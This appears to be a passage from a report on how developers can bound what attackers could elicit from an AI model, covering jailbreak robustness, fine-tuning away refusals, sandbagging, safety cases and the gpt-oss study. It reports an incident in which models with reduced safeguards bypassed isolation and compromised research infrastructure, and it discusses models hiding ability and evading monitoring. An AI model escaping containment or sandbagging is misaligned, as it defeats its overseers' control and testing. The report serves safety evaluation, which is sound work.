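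Research on image classifiers gives some idea of how far results carry over to new attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 classifiers to resist various attacks and tested them on others, such as adding randomly placed snowflakes whose intensity and direction were chosen to cause errors. A score of 100 meant that a classifier resisted an attack as well as models trained on that attack. Training against moderate ℓ∞ attacks, which change each pixel by up to a set amount, gave a score of 72 on ℓ∞ attacks and 42 on the unseen ones. Making that amount eight times as large in training raised the first score to 88 but lowered the second to 32. Training on two kinds of attack at once took twice the computing power of training on the better one alone, and raised the best unseen score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

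In a later version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) expanded the collection to 19 attacks and used eight for their main test. A standard ResNet-50 classifier averaged 1.6 percent accuracy under those eight. A ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks averaged 10 percent, so some of the resistance carried over. But its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was 39 percent, and under the eight unseen attacks it ranged from 24 percent down to 0.7 percent for the attack that an attacker would choose.

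These experiments tested defences rather than upper bounds, so they are evidence only about whether new attacks resemble old ones. They still suggest that the held-out attacks should differ in kind, since adding a second familiar attack may achieve little. They also suggest that if the developer later retrains its model to resist known jailbreaks, it should repeat the held-out tests, because the retraining could make other attacks more effective.

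### Attacking activations in place of unknown inputs

As with embeddings, an attacker who could set one layer's activations freely could reproduce the effect of any prompt of the same length, including one nobody has thought of.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to train models. The method searches for small changes to a layer's activations that make the model fail, then trains the model to behave well despite them. Because the size of the changes is limited, the search can't reproduce the effects of some prompts. Nobody can tell whether a future prompt's effects will fall within the limit, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is difficult to choose in a principled way. If it is very large, the search might find failures that no prompt could cause, because some activations don't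 correspond to any real input.

The results are promising for images. Casper and colleagues tested classifiers on 18 attacks they had kept out of training. Their method improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack by 68 percent more than training on altered images did. The evidence for language models is thinner. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, the tests included no jailbreaks, and the results depended on which layer the researchers chose. In some runs, training even strengthened backdoors, hidden triggers that the researchers had planted in the model.

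*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version of the method that targets the changes at particular harmful behaviours. This version is closer to what our developer needs, because the developer's claim concerns one kind of behaviour. For now, attacks on activations are a sensible addition to the bounding method, but there is no good evidence that they cover every unseen prompt.

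### New tasks

The developer's 100 questions represent a much longer list of questions an attacker might ask. If the developer drew them at random from that list, the copies' score on the whole list is probably within about 9 points of 25. If the developer chose them because they were easy to write or grade, there is no statistical basis for such a range.

Redwood treats this extrapolation as a separate step of an evaluation. Evaluators choose a measure of risk, build a test that resembles the dangerous task, elicit the model's best performance on the test, and then extrapolate to the real risk. The dominance claim helps only with the elicitation step. It might also hold on one kind of task and fail on another, as the weak carry-over between the two biology tests in the Llama experiment suggests.

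The value of better elicitation varies with the task. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds, the programs that supply a model's instructions, tools and memory. It tested them on assistant tasks such as finding facts across web pages and files. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 3 percentage points on the easiest tasks and 28 on harder ones. These figures exclude attempts affected by a software fault. If those attempts count as failures, the gaps are 13 and 14 points, so the contrast is uncertain.

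Repeated tries also help more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that separate parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works in a computer environment that keeps its state. Giving the copies 20 tries is therefore a stronger test on pathogen questions than it would be on a long hacking exercise.

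Fine-tuning can also provide much of the benefit of a better scaffold on one task but not on another. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, used an AI model to improve the scaffold around small Qwen models without changing their weights. On travel planning, fine-tuning on the resulting transcripts gave the models much of the same benefit under the old scaffold. On web browsing, the gain came from showing the model two pages of its history instead of one. Fine-tuning on the transcripts didn't add to that gain, and it can't supply a page that the model isn't shown.

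The developer can use statistics to extend its result to more questions of the same kind, but it needs new held-out tests for a different kind of task.

### Later attackers with better tools

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one with every option the defender assumed and at least one more. Next year's attackers fit this definition well, since they will have today's methods and any invented in the meantime. Even a perfect bound on today's methods may therefore be too low next year, so the developer needs some idea of how quickly the best score rises.

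METR (2024), which evaluates AI agents, tried to measure this to help set safety margins. It tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks in coding, research and computer use. OpenAI's training after the initial text prediction stage raised the success rate from 5 to 30 percent. METR then put considerable effort into better prompts and tools, and into a second model that chose among possible actions, but this raised the rate only to 38 percent, a gain that could be due to chance. METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well as an agent. The larger gain from OpenAI's training suggests that if developers set a bound by testing a half-trained model, their own later training can push the model past it.

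Later studies have found larger gains from scaffolds alone. Starace cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62 percent with more. The data didn't support his prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, five runs of automatic scaffold improvement gained between 5 and 14 points and three gained nothing.

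Those experiments also compared a better scaffold with fine-tuning. The table gives scores out of 100 on held-out travel-planning tasks, using the better of two LoRA settings.

| Model | Original, old scaffold | Original, improved scaffold | Fine-tuned, old scaffold | Fine-tuned, improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16 | 30 | 29 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 44 | 45 | 45 |

A fine-tuned copy tested with the old scaffold scored about the same as the original model with the improved one. With the other LoRA setting, the larger model's fine-tuned copy scored only 37 under the old scaffold, 7 points below the original with the improved one. The comparison also favored fine-tuning, because the training transcripts came from the improved scaffold, which an evaluator wouldn't have had at the time. A bound from a fine-tuned copy with today's tools may therefore fail once ordinary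 users get better tools.

Attackers can also spend more on running the model. McFadyen and colleagues gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens, and scores kept rising on several tests, including in cybersecurity. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so tests with a fixed token budget may underestimate each new generation by more. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that less than $36 of computing could improve a hacking agent's performance by more than 40 percent. Refining the prompts worked better than repeating the same attempt, so repeated attempts can't fully replace a skilled attacker.

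But using more tokens doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget barely improved one model's performance on a cybersecurity test. The developer should therefore measure gains on its own model before relying on a figure from another model.

### Setting a margin and an expiry date

Because attackers improve, Redwood proposes that the developer bound a fixed deployment and repeat the evaluation as conditions change. The developer assumes today's tools and training methods, or slightly better ones, and makes a claim that holds only for a limited time. It also forecasts improvements so that it can finish the next evaluation before the old bound fails.

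Our developer's copies scored 25, and its limit is 50. It allows 9 points for pathogen questions outside the test. It allows another 4 for exceptions, because that was the most by which any prompt had beaten the fine-tuned copies of its earlier models. This leaves

50 − 25 − 9 − 4 = 12

points for later improvements. If improvements add *g* points a year, the bound lasts 12/*g* years.

METR's experiment offers a rough value for *g*, because its scaffolds represented about a year of its own progress. At 8 points a year, the bound would last 18 months. But the two success rates each had an error of about 6 points either way, so the true gain could have been as high as

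8 + √(6² + 6²) ≈ 16.5,

which would use up the 12 points in about nine months. Both rates came from the same tasks, so this upper figure is probably too cautious as a matter of statistics. On the other hand, METR warns that the gain might have been larger with full access to the weights, or on dangerous tasks that OpenAI had not already trained GPT-4 to do well.

METR's figure also comes from an old model, a common problem with published results. *Frontier Lag* found that the median paper tested models that scored 10.45 points below the best available on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, and that this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The developer would do better to estimate *g* by running its copies with last year's tools and with today's. Scores of 19 and 25 would suggest a gain of 6 points a year.

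It should also test several token budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. Suppose the copies score 25 at the planned budget and 29 at ten times that budget. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, attackers could gain those 4 points without new ideas, which would use up a third of the allowance.

A yearly rate can be misleading because progress is uneven. The improved scaffold added 13 points for the smaller Qwen model in the table, and a similar jump on the pathogen questions would use up the whole allowance at once. The developer therefore needs a trigger for early retesting as well as an expiry date:

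> This bound covers version 1.1 on our own servers for nine months. We will start a new evaluation after five months, or immediately if new tools raise our copies' score to 31. If we have not finished it within nine months, the model will stop answering questions about pathogens.

The trigger of 31 leaves half the allowance for improvements that arrive during the new evaluation. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out that repeating a test a year later may not give comparable results if the model can search the internet, because more information will be available. This makes it harder to tell how much the tools have improved, but the bound should still use the new score, since attackers can read the new pages too.

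### What the developer cannot take back

An expiry date is useful only if the developer can act on it. Redwood's approach works while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can add filters or switch the model off. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, the developer can't recall the copies even if a later evaluation shows that the model has become dangerous.

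If a developer releases the weights, the margin has to cover every future improvement in elicitation, because people can keep the weights indefinitely. If those improvements add 8 points a year, a 12-point margin lasts 18 months. Redwood doubts that a developer could build a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". The developer might reply that attackers will have moved on to better open models by the time the margin runs out. That could well be true, and it affects how much risk the release adds, but it doesn't put an upper bound on what the model can do.

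Answers from a hosted model also leave the developer's control. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on harmless-looking outputs from safeguarded frontier models. In a hazardous area of chemistry, this closed about 40 percent of the gap between an open model and a frontier model without safeguards. The effect grew with the frontier model's capability and the amount of training data. The test had only eight tasks and relied on an AI judge, though the judge agreed with human experts on 88 percent of the answer pairs they compared.

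Suppose an open model gets useful answers to 10 of the pathogen questions and a frontier model without safeguards gets 60. Recovering 40 percent of the gap would bring the open model to

10 + 0.4 × (60 − 10) = 30.

If the next frontier model could get 90, the same share would bring the open model to 42. The frontier developer's bound could still hold, because the dominance claim compares ways of eliciting answers from one model, and the dangerous answers come from the open model. Bounding this risk would require a separate evaluation of the open models, which would keep what they had already learned from the frontier model even if it were switched off.

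## Using the bound in a safety case

The people deciding whether to release version 1.1 need to know whether strangers could use it to do serious harm, and the developer's test score of 25 doesn't show this by itself. A safety case states the premises that connect the score to a conclusion about harm, so that a reviewer can challenge each one.

### Where the bound fits in the argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even with every restriction removed. A control argument is that it couldn't do so given its restrictions, such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would behave well even if it could do harm, and a deference argument is that AI advisers that have proved credible judge the system to be safe.

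An upper bound from fine-tuning mainly supports inability arguments. In the standard form, a red team lists the ways that people or the model itself might cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe to test and which the model would have to manage before it could carry out any of those plans. The other premises are that

- the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning
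- fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities
- the model will not gain those abilities while it is in use
- the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies.

Clymer and colleagues give an example proxy task that closely resembles our developer's. Its danger sign is more than 50 percent accuracy on questions about developing biological weapons.

The dominance claim supports the premise that fine-tuning is reliable, and Clymer and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind that premise are poorly understood. Our developer also has to claim that the weights will stay secure, because the bound covers only people who send the model text, and someone with the weights could train the model on textbooks. A pure inability argument wouldn't need this claim, which is normally part of a control argument.

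Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, give a more detailed inability argument for hacking. They begin with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One attacker is a technical person without hacking expertise who looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They use hacking exercises in place of that scenario to test whether the model could raise such a person to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity. For each step of the argument, they add a side claim stating what must be true for the step to work. They call reasons a claim might fail "defeaters".

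The bound belongs near the bottom of the template, in the side claim that the testers drew out the model's full ability. That claim holds only if the testers tried hard enough and the model wasn't sandbagging. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues say testers should ideally continue until they know of no method that would predictably raise the score much. This condition is weaker than dominance because it covers only methods the testers know about. Two of the template's defeaters also apply to our developer: attackers may keep improvements secret, and a government may have better training data than the testers. The suggested remedy is a cautious danger threshold, which has the same effect as a safety margin.

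The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the template a proof of concept. A full safety case might also have to show that the developer has a sound safety culture and properly trained staff.

The template treats each claim as simply true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities in future. That would show how quickly doubts add up. If an argument has six independent premises and the developer is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all six are true is

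0.95^6 ≈ 0.74.

If a premise is false, the argument no longer rules out a catastrophe, though one won't necessarily happen. But Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, and an argument with a 26 percent chance of a false premise can't by itself show that the chance is that low.

### OpenAI's release of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two language models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

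The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without harming its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

The biology results show why testing only the released model would have been misleading. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent, but it fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

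Fine-tuning made much less difference to hacking. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75 percent of them.

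OpenAI compared these scores with those of o3, a model available only through its service. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its policy requires strong safeguards before release. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on external biology tests and no better on hacking.

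The argument is that o3 is below High and gpt-oss is roughly no more capable than o3 even after fine-tuning, so gpt-oss is below High too. This avoids having to decide what score would be dangerous. But OpenAI was already treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and the comparison doesn't show how close o3 was to that level.

The researchers also asked how much danger gpt-oss would add, given that people could already download other models. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest open model, but the researchers hadn't fine-tuned the others, so the comparison probably overstated the added danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* still warns that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release adds much.

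| Premise | Support in the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|
| Training removed the refusals | Tested: refusals fell to almost zero |
| Training left general ability intact | Tested on general benchmarks |
| More computing at test time would add little | Partly tested: voting among answers did not help in biology, but repeated attempts helped in hacking |
| No attacker will elicit more than this training did | Assumed |
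| The test scores track real danger | Mostly assumed: most tasks were harmless substitutes |
| o3 is below the danger level | Taken from OpenAI's earlier decision |
| Later methods will add little | Assumed |

The gpt-oss study did not use held-out attacks or locked models to test the dominance claim, which is the premise that no attacker will elicit more. The researchers acknowledge that they had limited training data and simple tools. Better tools can help a great deal. In an experiment by Riegler and colleagues, a small model found all nine planted software flaws when it worked inside a hand-built pipeline, but on its own it confirmed none of them in crash tests. The gpt-oss study also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, and Clymer and colleagues regard failure after reinforcement learning as weaker evidence of inability than failure after training on good demonstrations.

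OpenAI roughly halved the biology text from several sources in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering training data didn't work. The result is also reassuring, because it suggests that an attacker who restored the missing text might not gain much.

OpenAI's researchers report that their findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, although the study was not meant to settle how risky the release was. That seems a reasonable use of a careful estimate of what one expert team could elicit in 2025. But the estimate isn't an upper bound on what anyone will ever elicit, which matters because the release can't be undone. OpenAI was able to withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, as Casper and colleagues point out, but it couldn't withdraw gpt-oss-120b,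 which people were later downloading more than three million times a month.

### What companies and regulators ask for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) asks testers to approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of a model by using a version that almost never refuses, the highest settings and the best available scaffolds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should add methods such as fine-tuning. A hosted model may therefore get only the low-refusal test, which could miss the kind of sandbagging that fooled testers in the auditing game. If a model sandbags, the framework calls for elicitation that overcomes it or "a conservative upper bound" based on results where the model wasn't sandbagging.

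The EU's code of practice expects elicitation to match the abilities of likely misusers. METR's (2025) outline of a company framework draws on the code and calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and appropriate safety margins. Neither phrase gives a number, so developers have to justify their own choices, possibly to a regulator. According to Riegler and colleagues, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them and restrict their availability.

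OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the EU code, comes closer to the kind of claim our developer needs. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. It also reports having treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

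This happened with Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. By September 1, further tests had convinced the company that Astra met that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework, so its elicitation rules may change.

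OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is unable to do serious harm through hacking, so it has to rely on safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would have to make this change as models improved. Upper bounds are still useful because a control argument needs evidence that attackers can't get past the safeguards. The proxy tasks for this argument measure how well people or models can evade monitoring and other restrictions.

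Running the stronger elicitation method can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking tests in which the company reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer needs good reason to believe it can contain a copy of its model before training that copy to be as dangerous as possible.

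### Whether a result can be more than a lower bound

The Preparedness Framework describes any one-time elicitation result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because tools and techniques keep improving. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats this. Yet OpenAI's researchers wrote that the gpt-oss study was meant to understand "the ceiling for adversarial misuse".

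Evaluators have good reasons to treat every result as a lower bound. Users of a popular model will spend far more time on it than testers can before release, and fine-tuning doesn't always make up for that, as the exceptions in the Llama experiment show. Calling a score an upper bound may also discourage people from looking for something worse.

A developer who reports only a lower bound and releases the model anyway is relying on a belief about the maximum, and reviewers can check that belief only if the developer writes it down. Goemans and colleagues make a similar case for their template, arguing that developers already rely on inability arguments, often without stating them, and that stating them shows where people disagree.

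OpenAI's warning is about improvements that arrive after the test, so it is compatible with a bound that expires, as Redwood Research proposes. Our developer claims only that today's score is a temporary bound, though that claim could still be wrong. A bound on released weights can't expire in this way, so OpenAI is right to be cautious about a model like gpt-oss.

A number can also make a result seem more certain than the evidence supports. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative risk threshold because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Our developer should therefore report 25 as a test score and not convert it into a probability of catastrophe.

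### A filled-in argument

Suppose the developer's training for version 1.1 also included correct answers to pathogen questions outside the test, in case the model was sandbagging. The copies' score of 25 includes any gain from this. The developer wants to conclude that, for nine months, version 1.1 won't give novices who use its text service serious help with a dangerous pathogen. This table sets out the argument, with invented evidence:

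| Premise | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger threshold:** fewer than 50 useful answers is not serious help | Trained biologists answer 58 questions unaided, and novices with a search engine answer 22 | Novices reach the biologists' level with help from a model that scores below 50 |
| **Proxy task:** the 100 questions represent the help a novice would need | The developer drew them at random from a longer list by outside experts and allows 9 points for sampling error | The list omits a step on which the model is unusually helpful |
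| **Measured bound:** 25 reflects what the copies can do | More seeds and longer training add nothing, and harmless biology scores hold up | A different training procedure scores much higher |
| **No hidden ability:** the training overcomes sandbagging | It recovered 58 of 60 hidden points in a locked copy | The model hides ability in a way that the locked copy did not |
| **Dominance:** no prompt beats the copies by more than 4 points | Outside teams got 14 and 18 from version 1.1, and the largest exception on earlier models was 4 points | A prompt gets 30 useful answers with today's tools |
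| **Margin:** better tools will add less than 12 points in nine months | The past year's tools added 6 points | New tools raise the copies' score to 37 |
| **Deployment:** the weights stay secure and the developer can withdraw the model | Outside experts tested the security, and staff rehearsed a shutdown | Someone steals the weights, or managers delay a shutdown to protect sales |

If the premises are true, the highest score that a prompt could reach on the longer list of questions is less than

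25 + 9 + 4 + 12 = 50.

A false premise doesn't always overturn the conclusion. If a prompt got 30 useful answers, it would exceed the allowance for exceptions by one point, and the developer could take that point from the allowance for better tools. Stolen weights would be much more serious, because none of the allowances covers them.

The developer can watch for new prompts and better tools after release. But it might never notice that the questions omitted an important step or that the model was hiding an ability, so it should examine its assumptions about both especially closely before release. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review the safety case alongside a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. They also want auditors to keep checking the safety case after release and to revoke approval if new evidence undermines it.

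### Wording for three strengths of evidence

With evidence like that in the table, the developer can publish an upper estimate, provided that it states the conditions:

> We estimate that, with today's tools, no text prompt will get version 1.1 to give useful answers to more than 29 of our 100 pathogen questions. Our fine-tuned copies of it answered 25, and in our tests on earlier models, no prompt beat the fine-tuned copies by more than four points. This estimate does not cover stolen weights. We will replace it within nine months, or sooner if new tools raise the copies' score to 31.

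Even here, "estimate" is more accurate than "guarantee".

If the developer has fine-tuned its model thoroughly but hasn't tested the dominance claim on its own models, it should report the score without calling it an upper bound. The evidence in the gpt-oss study is about this strong.

> Fine-tuned copies of version 1.1 gave useful answers to 25 of our 100 pathogen questions. In published tests on other models, fine-tuning usually scored at least as high as the prompts tested. We have not tested this on our model, so a prompt might score higher.

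If the developer has tested only prompts, or its fine-tuning failed to unlock a locked copy, it has only a lower bound:

> The best prompts in our tests got useful answers to 18 of our 100 pathogen questions. Other prompts may get more, so we cannot rule out that the model exceeds our limit of 50.
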